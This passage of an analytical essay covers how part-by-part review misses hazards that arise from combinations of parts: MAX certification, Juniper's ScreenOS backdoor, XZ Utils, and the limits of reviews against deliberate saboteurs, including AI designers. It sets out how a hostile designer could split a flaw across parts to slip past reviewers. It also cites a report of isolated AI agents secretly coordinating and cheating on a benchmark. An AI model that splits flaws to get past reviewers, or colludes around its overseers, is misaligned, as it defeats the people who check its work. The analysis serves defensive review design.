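The FAA approved the MAX as a new version of the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. Under its changed-product rule, a manufacturer has to assess only the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the assessment because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. In an N-squared diagram, the rule would lead a reviewer to trace a changed part's outputs but ignore its inputs. The review team recommended that the FAA also consider "areas affecting a change".

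According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. The review team thought the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects, and noted that it did not require analyzing all interactions at the whole-aircraft level.

Under the rule, Boeing also submitted many revised 737 NG documents, which left the description of MCAS scattered across several of them. The safety analyses were scattered too, and nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Some FAA staff knew of MCAS, but separate groups received different pieces of the information, and the documents would not have made its sensor inputs or the limits of its authority clear. Important assumptions were in Boeing's internal coordination sheets, while the FAA received summaries, which came too late to influence the design.

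The team believed that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded a special paper on this new use of the stabilizer. Writing it would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. The team made this judgement after two crashes, but it is plausible because the necessary facts were simple once someone had gathered them.

FAA officials asked about cumulative effects when they were deciding how much training pilots would need to move from the NG to the MAX. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering them and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

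The FAA also relied heavily on Boeing employees, some of whom it authorised to approve work on its behalf. It initially delegated about 40 percent of the project's certification plans and later delegated more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those as well. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

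These staff numbers alone are weak evidence, since the two organisations had different jobs. The team considered delegation normal and safe as long as the regulator stays involved, but concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

A test in Boeing's engineering simulator could have missed how hard the manual trim wheel could be to turn, which was one part of the problem. The simulator did not reproduce the forces on the wheel when the team tried it, so a pilot who practised the recovery there would not have learned how much effort the real wheel could take.

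### What the second review found

After the crashes, the FAA delegated none of the approvals for the redesigned MCAS. More than 40 of its staff worked on the project full time over 22 months, for a total of over 60,000 hours. The FAA also reviewed Boeing's integrated safety analysis of MCAS and the larger trim system it belongs to, including the equipment connected to it on both sides.

This work found a hazard that the accident investigations had not identified. A very unlikely fault in a flight control computer could have moved the stabilizer incorrectly, and the pilots would have had to react in time. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two computers and stops erroneous commands. It also found that some of the trim system's wiring did not meet the FAA's separation requirements.

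The new MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops while the pilot still has enough elevator movement left to control the aircraft.

The computer fault is good evidence for reviewing a function as a whole, because the reviewers found it without a lead from any accident. However, they already knew that the stabilizer was dangerous and had far more time for one function than a normal certification allows.

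### How MCAS compares with a deliberate flaw

MCAS is a borderline case of a distributed flaw. The hazard required both the software and a sensor that could be wrong without any sign of it, and limiting the software's authority would have removed the hazard. But a competent reviewer looking only at MCAS could have objected that it relied on one sensor and had no such limit. FAA guidance described fail-safe techniques that Boeing could have used, and Boeing had instructed its designers to eliminate hazards before relying on pilots. Like the Hyatt Regency walkway, MCAS had a local defect that an interaction made much worse. The crashes also began with a false sensor reading, so they were partly component failures.

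A saboteur would presumably choose features that looked more acceptable than a single sensor input. If reviewers can miss a weakness that visible, they can probably miss a better-disguised one under the same conditions. The ordinary practice of revising old documents scattered the documentation for the MAX, so a saboteur would not need to scatter it deliberately. Boeing also had a real problem to solve at low speed, so a saboteur could have made the late change to MCAS without lying about its purpose.

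The case is weaker evidence of how well reviewers recognise a dangerous combination when they have all the facts. Many of the FAA's staff never had a full description of MCAS, so their failure to object does not show that they would have misjudged one. One aircraft, chosen because it crashed, also cannot show how often fragmented review misses hazards. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in a record of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. But those flights tested the process mostly against honest mistakes, so the record may not carry over to a designer who studies what reviewers leave out.

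### Replies and reforms

In November 2020, the FAA responded that most of the team's broader recommendations, including the proposal to judge every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, were matters for future policy that needed research and coordination. It had applied much of the advice to the MAX itself, and pointed to the integrated analysis and its decision to delegate nothing.

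Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, dated 27 December 2020 in the U.S. Code. According to AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal*, the act tightened oversight of delegation. Section 117 covers changed products, and the FAA cites it in its *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026).

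Two FAA rules followed in 2024. In April, FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement for a formal safety management system to more companies, including holders of production certificates, which let them build approved designs. The review team had suggested such systems as one way to make safety engineers independent of designers. In August, FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for safety assessments, including those of flight controls. A working group had recommended an update in this area in 2001, and the review team had urged the FAA to speed it up. According to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024), the new criteria apply to newly certified aircraft.

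The changed-product rule has taken longer. Aviation Daily's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* gave the end of 2025 as the FAA's target. But the advisory committee that the FAA set up in 2024 was still working in July 2026, when it submitted the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026). Its 28 recommendations include a revised definition of "affected area" and a standard method for finding them, which manufacturers would repeat until they had checked that the list was complete. The FAA doesn't have to adopt any of the recommendations. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists no proposal on changed products between 6 July and 14 September 2026.

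In June 2026 the FAA proposed to modernise its standards for large aircraft, a change it calls deregulatory. It expects lower costs and faster approvals, with safety at least as good as under the current rules. The FAA's March 2026 charter still describes the changed-product rule as covering a change and the areas it affects, the same wording that left the angle-of-attack sensors out of the MAX's assessment.

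## What changes when a designer chooses the combination on purpose

The accidents described so far needed some bad luck. Mercury-Redstone 1 had to rise slowly enough for a relay to close, and Ariane 5 had to fly a trajectory that made one number in its software too large. Most combinations of features are harmless, so honest engineers usually avoid the dangerous ones without knowing they exist, but a hostile designer can search for one.

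Anderson and Needham describe the same difference in computer security in *Programming Satan's Computer*. They study protocols, which are exchanges of about two to five messages that let computers identify users and approve transactions. In *Security Engineering*, Schneier calls a machine that suffers random errors "Murphy's computer". Satan's computer is a network that an opponent controls, and it gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

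One British bank stored the encrypted PIN and account number on the magnetic strip of each customer's card, but nothing linked the two. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Random damage to the strip would rarely produce another customer's account number, so ordinary reliability tests would probably not have exposed the weakness.

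Opponents can also be slow to find such flaws. Anderson and Needham report that a flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for 12 years, and a flaw in another, which Needham helped design, for 17. Outsiders had to discover these honest mistakes, but someone who plants a flaw already knows where it is.

### Why failure statistics stop helping

Suppose one design in 1,000 has an unusual feature in its controller, one in 1,000 has an unusual feature in its valve, and the two features are dangerous together. If the features occur independently, one design in a million has both. A designer who deliberately includes only the valve feature raises the chance of the dangerous combination to one in 1,000, and one who includes both features makes it certain.

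The overall risk then depends on how common hostile designers are. If a fraction q of designers are hostile and each succeeds with probability s, the fraction of designs with the dangerous pair is about

1/1,000,000 + q × s.

If one designer in 10,000 is hostile and half of those succeed, the second term is one in 20,000, which is 50 times the first. Better data on accidental anomalies improve only the estimate of the first term, and nobody has good figures for the second, least of all for AI designers.

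Regulators generally keep sabotage out of such calculations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessments for airliner systems, sets a target that failures that would kill several people should occur, on average, no more than about once per billion flight hours. Its definition of the external events that engineers must consider excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". An aircraft can therefore meet the target without anyone estimating the risk of sabotage. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a US court accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's conclusion that the risk assessment techniques of the time gave no meaningful basis for measuring sabotage risk in nuclear power.

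Under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance, analysts begin a sabotage assessment of a nuclear facility without estimating a probability. They assume that the saboteur succeeds, ignore all protective measures, and assess whether the radioactive material on site could cause unacceptable consequences. If it could not, the analysis ends. The guidance covers people who attack a facility, including insiders, rather than its designers, but design reviewers could start the same way, by assuming that the worst permitted features coincide and assessing how bad the result would be.

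Under FAA rules, no single failure may be catastrophic, and several failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By analogy, reviewers should not count on two features being unlikely to occur together when the same designer chose both. The rule doesn't apply directly, because the FAA defines a failure as a part no longer working as intended, and the parts in a distributed flaw work as specified.

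### The argument

The case that part-by-part review is weaker against deliberate flaws than against accidents has five premises:

1. Reviewers see one part and its ICDs.
2. Some hazards depend only on the combination of parts.
3. The designer knows how the review divides up the design.
4. The designer influences at least two parts.
5. Each feature has a plausible engineering reason.

If all five conditions are true, the designer can choose a combination that no reviewer is responsible for judging, and each reviewer will have a good reason to approve their own part. Even without a saboteur, accidents get through when reviews are narrow and hazards arise from how parts combine. A saboteur also knows how the review works, can influence several parts and has an explanation ready for each feature.

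### Do reviewers see only one part?

Few real reviews are this narrow. The FAA requires airliner systems to be safe when "considered both separately and in relation to other systems", and expects manufacturers to plan for the functional and physical relationships between them. Engineers must also consider conditions inside the aircraft, such as vibration, leaks, and heat or electromagnetic emissions from nearby equipment. NASA reviews complete missions too.

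But reviewers who are required to consider relationships between parts must still work out which ones matter. A design with 100 parts has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 groups of three. An engineer who works 1,800 hours a year and spends an hour on each would need almost three years for the pairs and about 90 for the groups of three. If each part has ten features worth checking, there are 495,000 pairs of features from different parts.

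The FAA says that exhaustive testing of integrated systems may be impossible, because engineers cannot determine every state of a system and of those it connects to, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers may instead use development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. This process is meant to catch mistakes, but if a hostile designer writes both the requirements and the design, checking one against the other may find nothing to correct.

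The counts exaggerate the reviewers' task, because reviewers can start from a hazard, such as too much pressure in a vessel, and trace back to the few parts that could cause it. The designer also has to find a dangerous combination among the harmless ones, and would probably start from a hazard too. But the designer still has an advantage, because one dangerous combination is enough, while the reviewers have to think of every serious hazard.

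### Can the danger be invisible in every part?

The documented accidents give some reason to doubt it. The Hyatt Regency's connection and MCAS both had defects that a careful reviewer could have found without looking at the rest of the design. Engineers also protect systems against dangers that nobody has foreseen. The FAA's principles of fail-safe design include safety margins, separation between systems, and limits on how much damage a failure can do. In the controller and valve example, a vessel that tolerated a total delay of 2 seconds instead of 1.2 would be safe with every permitted pair, so nobody would need to find the pairs that exceed 1.2 seconds.

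The argument depends only on some hazards being invisible to part-by-part review, and the Mercury-Redstone 1 failure seems to have come from one. If such hazards are rare, a project is unlikely to run into one by accident, but that gives little protection against a designer who searches for one.

The point about margins is harder to answer, because a margin protects against both accidents and sabotage. But it works only for the quantity it applies to. Extra strength in the vessel doesn't stop two machines from shaking a floor when they run at the same speed. Someone other than the designer should set the margins, as with the limits in an ICD.

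### What the designer knows about the review

Reviewers could keep secret which parts they will examine together. Suppose they divide the 100 parts into ten groups of ten, and one team examines each group as a whole. If they draw the groups at random, two particular parts have a 9/99, or one in 11, chance of landing in the same group. A designer who knows the groups in advance can reduce that chance to zero by splitting the flaw between two parts in different groups.

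If reviewers draw the groups at random after the design is finished, the chance that one team sees both parts returns to one in 11. Eight separate draws raise that chance to 53 percent. Flaws that need three parts are harder to catch, since one draw puts all three in the same group only about 0.7 percent of the time.

A team that sees both parts may still fail to recognise the danger, and random groups would put together specialists with little in common. The main reviews also can't be very secret, because they follow the boundaries between subsystems and the designer needs the ICDs to do the work. But reviewers can add unannounced checks to the normal schedule. Nuclear security already treats some of this information as sensitive. The IAEA's guidance has a section on protecting the documents that identify a facility's vital areas, which contain the equipment that most needs protection. Of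 the five premises, the designer's knowledge of the review is probably the easiest for reviewers to weaken.

### Influence over two parts

A strong objection, when the designers are human, is that an organisation can give the two parts to different teams or companies. A saboteur then needs an accomplice, who may refuse, make a mistake or report the plan. Without one, the saboteur controls only one part and has to hope that the other happens to have the right feature, which brings the odds in the first example back to one in 1,000.

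It is weaker where people influence parts they don't design. The engineer responsible for one side of an interface negotiates the ICD and can ask for limits that shape the other side. A systems engineer who divides a requirement among ten subsystems influences all ten. An AI system that designs every part has this influence from the start.

The organisation could instead give each part to a separate AI agent, but the agents might coordinate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate discovered a way to communicate. The agents divided up work, though they sometimes came into conflict.

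Those agents spent several days trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They did not have to predict how two subsystems would behave together or keep matching features in place through months of review. The incident is good evidence that agents can get around the separation between them, but weak evidence that they could sabotage an engineering design together.

### A reason for every feature

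Having to give a plausible reason restricts the designer, because other engineers can test it. If the designer claims that a slow valve prevents damaging pressure waves in the pipe, someone can calculate whether a faster valve would cause them.

But many designs leave choices open, and the designer doesn't have to lie about those. If a machine works equally well at a thousand speeds, somebody has to pick one, and no reviewer will find the choice suspicious. Features can also have real benefits. MCAS solved a handling problem, and a slower valve may be cheaper.

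Anderson and Needham recommend that protocol designers state their goals and starting assumptions explicitly. Reviewers could likewise require equipment designers to record which values are free, and then have someone else choose among them. If a second person picks one machine's speed at random from the thousand options, the chance that it matches the other machine's speed is again one in 1,000, whatever the designer intended.

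Deliberately choosing a dangerous combination works only when such combinations are rare. If the controller takes one second, a valve delay picked at random between 0 and 1 second makes the vessel unsafe 80 percent of the time. Ordinary tests should find a hazard that common, as long as someone times the assembled system and knows the 1.2-second limit.

### What a saboteur has to get right

Even if all five premises hold, the designer still has to produce a combination that works. Honest engineers often mispredict how parts will behave together, even though they can run tests openly, discuss the results and correct the design. A saboteur has less help, since testing the dangerous combination would leave a record and invite questions. The effect may be weaker than predicted. For example, if the engineers who calculated the vessel's limit were cautious, the vessel might tolerate 1.5 seconds,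 and a planted delay of 1.3 seconds would do nothing. If the effect is stronger than predicted, it may appear while engineers are still testing the system, and they will then look for the cause. An AI system with accurate simulations would have an advantage, but its operators could keep and inspect records of what it simulated.

According to the IAEA, a successful saboteur must also defeat the facility's safety systems and its plans for managing accidents, as well as its physical protection. For example, too much pressure in a vessel may open a relief valve, set off an alarm or prompt an operator to shut the plant down. A designer could try to weaken these protections too, but the flaw would then involve more parts.

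Each feature that the flaw needs makes the plan more likely to fail. Projects change designs for unrelated reasons, such as cost, weight or a supplier closing, and any of these changes may remove a needed feature. Someone may also ask about a feature and so expose the flaw. If each feature has an 80 percent chance of surviving later changes and a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, and these chances are independent, a plan that needs two features has about a 52 percent chance of remaining intact and unnoticed, and a plan that needs four has about a 27 percent chance.

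| Parts in the flaw | Survives later changes | Escapes notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 52% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 37% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 19% |

The percentages are invented, and better estimates would require experiments that plant flaws and count how many reviewers find. The chances of escaping notice also may not be independent, because a reviewer who becomes suspicious of one feature may look harder at the others, which would make discovery more likely than the table shows. But a designer who stays with the project can try to restore a feature that someone has changed, although normal ICD procedures require another recorded request with a written justification. Since a flaw in two parts is the most likely to last, and there are far fewer pairs than triples, reviewers with limited time should probably start with pairs.

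Manufacturing tolerances make any flaw that depends on a precise match unreliable. Suppose a designer sets two machines to speed 500, but each one leaves the factory with a speed that is a random whole number from 498 to 502. The two speeds match exactly only one time in five. The false touchdown signals of the Mars landers also varied in length, and the software might miss the shorter ones, so a saboteur who relied on such a signal could not have been sure of the result.

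A larger effect occurs despite the tolerances but is easier to find. If the controller and the valve each take 0.7 seconds, give or take 0.05, the total is between 1.3 and 1.5 seconds, always above the vessel's limit of 1.2. Anyone who times the two together will find that it is over the limit.

Software avoids most of this difficulty. A number in a program is identical in every copy, and a designer can run the combined code far more easily than a combined pump and pipe. This may help explain why the two clearest deliberate cases, the backdoors in Juniper's firewalls and in the XZ Utils compression tools, are in software.

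## Two software backdoors that spanned several components

A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's protection. Two well-documented backdoors each depended on several components. One was in ScreenOS, the operating system of Juniper Networks' NetScreen firewalls, and the other was in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux. Somebody acted deliberately in both cases, but much of what each backdoor needed came from other people who, as far as is known, meant no harm.

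### Juniper's random numbers and VPN keys

In December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS that could let an attacker decrypt virtual private network (VPN) connections, which are encrypted links across the public internet. The customers at risk included telecommunications companies and US military agencies, according to The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021). In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues used dozens of versions of the software to determine how the flaw worked.

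Encryption needs numbers that outsiders cannot predict. A device usually computes them with a pseudorandom number generator, which keeps a small secret state and expands it into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later number.

ScreenOS had a generator called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed. It works with points on an elliptic curve. Points can be added, and multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. This is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. Dual EC has two public points, P and Q, and repeats two steps:

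1. It multiplies P by its current state. The x-coordinate of the result becomes the new state, s.
2. It multiplies Q by s and outputs 30 of the 32 bytes of that result's x-coordinate.

An attacker who knows a number d for which P = dQ can work out the generator's next state from its output. The output leaves out 2 of the 32 bytes of the x-coordinate of sQ, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer little time. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, whose x-coordinate is the next state. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this weakness in 2007. No publicly known attack works without d.

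Juniper said in 2013 that, as precautions, it used its own point Q and used Dual EC only to supply starting values for a second generator, X9.31. The second generator was meant to keep raw Dual EC output from leaving the device.

To open a VPN connection, the two ends carry out a key exchange. Each picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it, and both then calculate the same key. Each also sends a nonce, a random number used once. An eavesdropper can usually read the first nonces, because the two ends do not yet have a key. ScreenOS took its nonces and its secret numbers from the same generator, which was safe only if nobody could work out the generator's state from a nonce.

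### The five changes of 2008

ScreenOS 6.2, released in October 2008, changed both the generator and the key exchange. Checkoway and colleagues list five changes:

1. Dual EC, with Juniper's own Q, now supplied the starting values for X9.31.
2. ScreenOS now fetched new starting values at every call instead of every 10,000 calls.
3. The masking routine and the routine that fetched starting values now shared a counter and a storage area.
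4. The nonces grew from 20 bytes to 32.
5. ScreenOS now prepared nonces in advance and kept them in a queue.

The third change disabled the masking. X9.31 was supposed to fill the 32-byte storage area 8 bytes at a time, in a loop that continued while the counter was at most 31. But the routine that fetched starting values used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop never ran. The storage area still held 32 bytes of raw Dual EC output, which ScreenOS returned as its random numbers. Some of ScreenOS's checks on X9.31 were in the same loop, so they didn't run either.

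The attack needed each of the first four changes. Without the second, the same mistake would have released raw output only once in 10,000 calls. Without the fourth, an eavesdropper would have seen only 20 of the 32 bytes, and guessing the other 12 is infeasible. Checkoway and colleagues estimate that an eavesdropper must see at least about 26 bytes for the attack to be practical.

The fifth change made the attack easier. An attacker can use a nonce to compute only the generator's later outputs, so attacking a single connection requires the device to generate the nonce before the secret number. With one VPN configured, ScreenOS did this at startup by filling its queues with outputs 1 to 4 as nonces and 5 and 6 as secret numbers, although the key exchange code appears to generate the secret number first. The first connection used outputs 1 and 5, so an attacker who saw its nonce could compute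 its secret number. Without the queues, the attacker would have had to watch several connections.

A reviewer of each part would have seen something like this:

| Part under review | What the reviewer saw | What the reviewer needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | A government-standard algorithm that gave the expected answers in its self-test | Who might know d, and whether raw output could leave the device |
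| Masking routine | An approved generator in a loop that seems to run four times per call | The other routine leaves the shared counter at 32 |
| Routine for starting values | Fresh values at every call, which looks more careful than before | The masking routine depends on the same counter and storage |
| Key exchange | 32-byte nonces, well within the permitted 8 to 256 bytes | The nonces are raw Dual EC output, and 26 bytes are enough |
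| Queues | Numbers prepared early so that connections open faster | An attacker benefits if the nonce comes first |

### A test on a real device

Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper VPN device to test their account. They chose their own d, computed the matching Q and installed it in the device's software, along with a new expected answer for the self-test. They then set up three VPN gateways with different versions of the key exchange or different ways of identifying the two ends, and recorded a connection to each. They decrypted each connection using only its own traffic. This is strong evidence that the flaw worked in practice, though not against every configuration. In one configuration the attacker must also guess the two ends' shared password, and in another, which encrypts the nonces, the attack fails.

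An accredited laboratory had evaluated ScreenOS for certification under the US government's standards for cryptographic products. The certificate listed X9.31 as the generator, but the laboratory did not notice that X9.31 never ran. Carelessness alone does not explain the oversight, because several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in that routine also missed the shared counter before Willem Pinckaers found it.

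Testing the device's output could not have revealed the flaw. To anyone without d, raw Dual EC output looks as random as masked output, and output made with one Q looks like output made with another.

ScreenOS is a borderline case of a distributed flaw. The longer nonces were acceptable within their own component, and going back to 20 bytes would have stopped the attack. But masking code that never runs is a defect inside the generator, so a reviewer had grounds to reject it. Even a competent reviewer would probably have missed it, since many people did while looking for it.

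### What was deliberate at Juniper

As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made the five changes. The changes look planned, since they arrived together and four were essential, but the released software does not show the reasons for them. In Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers*, employees say that the Pentagon tied some future contracts to Dual EC, and that Juniper added it to satisfy a large customer even though some engineers were concerned. That would explain the first change but not the shared counter or the longer nonces, which could be ordinary mistakes and choices.

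The undisputed sabotage came about four years later. By August or September 2012, an intruder had replaced the x-coordinate of Q in Juniper's source code and the expected answer in Dual EC's self-test, so the test still passed. Presumably the intruder had chosen the new Q to match a known d. From then until December 2015, Juniper distributed software whose VPN traffic the intruder could probably read.

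Bloomberg attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. About five years after the disclosure, CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* reported that the US government had not publicly said who was responsible.

Somebody also added a fixed password to ScreenOS before April 2013, which gave administrator access to anyone who knew it. This second backdoor was entirely within the login code, but it too went unnoticed until the 2015 review. The Dual EC flaw may therefore have lasted so long partly because Juniper's code review was poor even at finding flaws confined to one component.

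### XZ Utils: from a test file to the SSH server

SSH is the standard way for administrators to log in to a remote Linux machine, and most machines use the OpenSSH project's server program to accept these logins. OpenSSH does not use XZ's compression library, but in early 2024 an attacker used that library to put a backdoor into the SSH server on several Linux distributions, which are ready-to-install software collections from suppliers such as Debian and Fedora.

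The attacker, who may have been one person or several, used the name Jia Tan. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) begins with Jia Tan's harmless contribution in October 2021. Lasse Collin maintained XZ alone and unpaid. In 2022, he received emails from people who were probably fictitious, complaining about slow progress and urging him to hand over control. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly. Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's contributions one by one on the project's website, Tukaani, and judged most of them sound. The earliest one he connects with the backdoor dates from January 2024.

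The backdoor reached the SSH server through work by several people:

- **Test files.** Jia Tan hid the backdoor's code in compressed files for testing XZ. A note that was much older than Jia Tan's involvement already explained that many of these files were made by hand and had no readable source.
- **Release packaging.** Linux distributors often build software from an archive that the project publishes, not directly from its source repository. Jia Tan's archive for version 5.6.0 contained an altered build script that extracted the hidden code and added it to the library. The script was not in the repository, but neither were several legitimate ones that the packaging process adds.
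- **The compression library.** In 2023, someone called Hans Jansen proposed a feature that lets the library choose the fastest checksum routine when a program starts. Collin reworked the proposal and Jia Tan merged it. The feature gave the backdoor an early opportunity to run.
- **The SSH server.** Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu had modified OpenSSH so that it could tell systemd, the program that starts services, when it was ready. They used systemd's own library for this, which in turn loaded XZ's.

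On the affected systems, the attacker could then send a hidden command at the start of an SSH session and run any program without logging in. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not modified OpenSSH in this way, so the attack did not work there.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer saw |
|---|---|
| XZ's source repository | More compressed test files, in a directory full of them |
| XZ's release archive | One build script among several that the repository does not contain |
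| XZ's library | A small speed improvement at startup |
| systemd | A dependency on a common compression library |
| A distributor's OpenSSH package | A modification that reports when the server is ready |
| OpenSSH's own source | No use of XZ at all |

Collin, who uses the name Larhzu online, notes that the test files are harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the repository. The altered script would also have done nothing without the files. But anyone who decoded either would have rejected it, so within XZ, the backdoor was a hidden function split into pieces. The dependencies that linked XZ to the SSH server were fully acceptable, because honest developers had created them for good reasons.

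On 29 February 2024, five days after the release of version 5.6.0, a developer proposed removing one of those dependencies by having systemd's library stop loading XZ's automatically. The proposal was part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack, and reports speculation that the proposal made the attacker hurry. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, but distributors had not yet adopted it when the backdoor was discovered.

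### How Andres Freund noticed

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that SSH logins on machines running a development version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. He traced the extra half second to XZ's library and at first thought somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but then found that the backdoor was in the project's own release. He told Debian and other distributors on 28 March and the public the next day, less than five weeks after that release.

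Other people had seen some of the same signs. Valgrind errors appeared in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a false explanation and a fix that did nothing, then repaired the backdoor by replacing the test files, supposedly to make them easier to reproduce. A saboteur who stays with a project can also mislead people who ask about the flaw.

The Intercept (2024) calls Freund's discovery inadvertent. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* also partly credits luck, but adds that free software lets a curious developer trace odd behaviour to its cause. That seems right, since a half-second delay is easy to ignore and Freund could explain it only because he could inspect every program involved. Most of the distributions that had adopted the new version were still test or development editions, so few people had installed it on important machines.

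### What the projects changed

OpenSSH's *Call for testing* describes code that OpenSSH's developers wrote to notify systemd, so distributors no longer need systemd's library for this. The code was released in version 9.8 on 1 July 2024. Ubuntu had already removed the library from its SSH server, citing the XZ backdoor as a reason to keep the server's dependencies to a minimum. Solar Designer (2024) reports that systemd's library now loads many of its own dependencies only when a program needs them.

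Collin released a clean version of XZ on 29 May 2024. Red Hat's *xz-5.6.2 is available* (2024) reproduces the release notes, which list changes that make the project easier to check. Collin dropped two tests whose input files were hard to reproduce, explained how to recreate some others, and stopped shipping documents that anyone can generate from the source. He also repaired a check that Jia Tan had disabled with a stray full stop, which was meant to detect a security feature used by XZ's command-line program.

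According to the notes, he also removed the startup feature because its speed benefit was too small to justify the complexity, "*NOT*" for security reasons. XZ again has a second maintainer, Sam James, according to Phoronix's *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed*.

### Which checks could have caught them

For ScreenOS, a fairly simple check on one part would probably have been enough. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that coverage analysis, which records which lines of a program run during a test, might have shown that the masking never took place. They also propose tracing every random number back to the function that produced it, so that a number straight from Dual EC would break a rule. Either check could have found the problem in 2008, before any intrusion.

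Neither would have found the intruder's change to Q, but ordinary change control might have. Reviewers could have compared each release's constants with an approved list kept outside the source code and asked the reason for any difference. The intruder altered the selftest's expected answer along with Q, so comparing that answer with a copy stored elsewhere would also have exposed the change. These checks would not have shown that the original Q was safe, because Juniper never explained how it generated that value.

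For XZ, a useful check was to build a second release archive from the repository and compare it with the published one. Collin did this for an earlier version, 5.4.5, after noticing that Jia Tan's archive recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. He found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison on version 5.6.0 would presumably have revealed the altered build script.

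The comparison is easier to read if untampered archives are nearly identical. In a note on a change to the project's code, Collin (2024) mentions two files that still differ between archives because they contain a creation date. LWN asks why projects publish archives that do not match their repositories. It also asks whether projects should keep test files away from the code that builds the product. If the build process had been unable to read the test files, it would have had nothing to extract.

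Someone responsible for the SSH server could also have listed every library it loads and asked why each was there. The list would have included XZ's compression library, which a login program has little use for. That would have given a reviewer reason to examine XZ as closely as the server itself, though it would not have proved that anything was wrong.

The intruder at Juniper changed a number, which added no work for the device and so caused no slowdown. Only someone who read the code could find the change, and it went undetected for more than three years. Juniper has not said what prompted its review. The XZ attacker had to add a function that searched the SSH server's memory every time the server started, and Freund noticed the delay. Reading the source would have helped less with XZ, because the hidden code was not in readable form and the script that activated it was not in the repository.

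Checkoway and colleagues described this difference six years before the XZ attack. ScreenOS already contained everything a backdoor needed except a Q the intruder could exploit. An attacker who starts with a program without such a weakness must generally make far more invasive changes, each of which risks discovery.

Both attackers relied on features that other people had designed, and both chose targets where those features were already in place. Juniper's intruder chose a product that had contained them for four years, and XZ's attacker chose a library that several distributors already loaded into their SSH servers. Separating design teams gives less protection against someone who can study the finished parts before choosing which one to alter.

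### Local auditability

From the Juniper case, Checkoway and colleagues derive a rule for people who write or review cryptographic code. The code must be "locally auditable", which means that a reader can understand what a function or module does by examining it alone. ScreenOS broke this rule in three places:

- A subroutine changed the counter that controlled the masking loop.
- One storage area served two purposes, first holding Dual EC's output and then supposedly X9.31's.
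- The queues reversed the order in which the key exchange appeared to generate its numbers.

In the previous version, ScreenOS 6.1, the masking routine had its own loop counter, which no other routine could change. A reader could therefore see from those few lines that the loop would run.

The rule also makes a reviewer's task easier. A reviewer could show that ScreenOS was insecure only by following the counter from one routine into another and back, which several experts failed to do. But the reviewer only had to notice that another routine could change the masking routine's counter to show that the masking routine was not locally auditable, and could then have sent the code back without knowing whether it was dangerous. Software can search for such shared variables automatically.

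Some legitimate code would also break the rule. Checkoway and colleagues point out that the government's certification guidelines call for some shared state, which conflicts with the rule. XZ's handmade test files would break it too, although developers need damaged files to test how a decompression program handles them. Collin's answer is to accept new files of this kind only with a program that generates them, so that a reviewer can read the program instead. Engineers can also apply the same principle when they design modules.

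Auditing each component of ScreenOS on its own would not have exposed everything. Anyone who read the key exchange could see the 32-byte nonce, and anyone who read the generator could see the value of Q. But to recognize the danger, a reviewer also had to know what the generator was putting into the nonce, and who had chosen Q and how, which was not in the code.

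## How well reviewers find planted flaws

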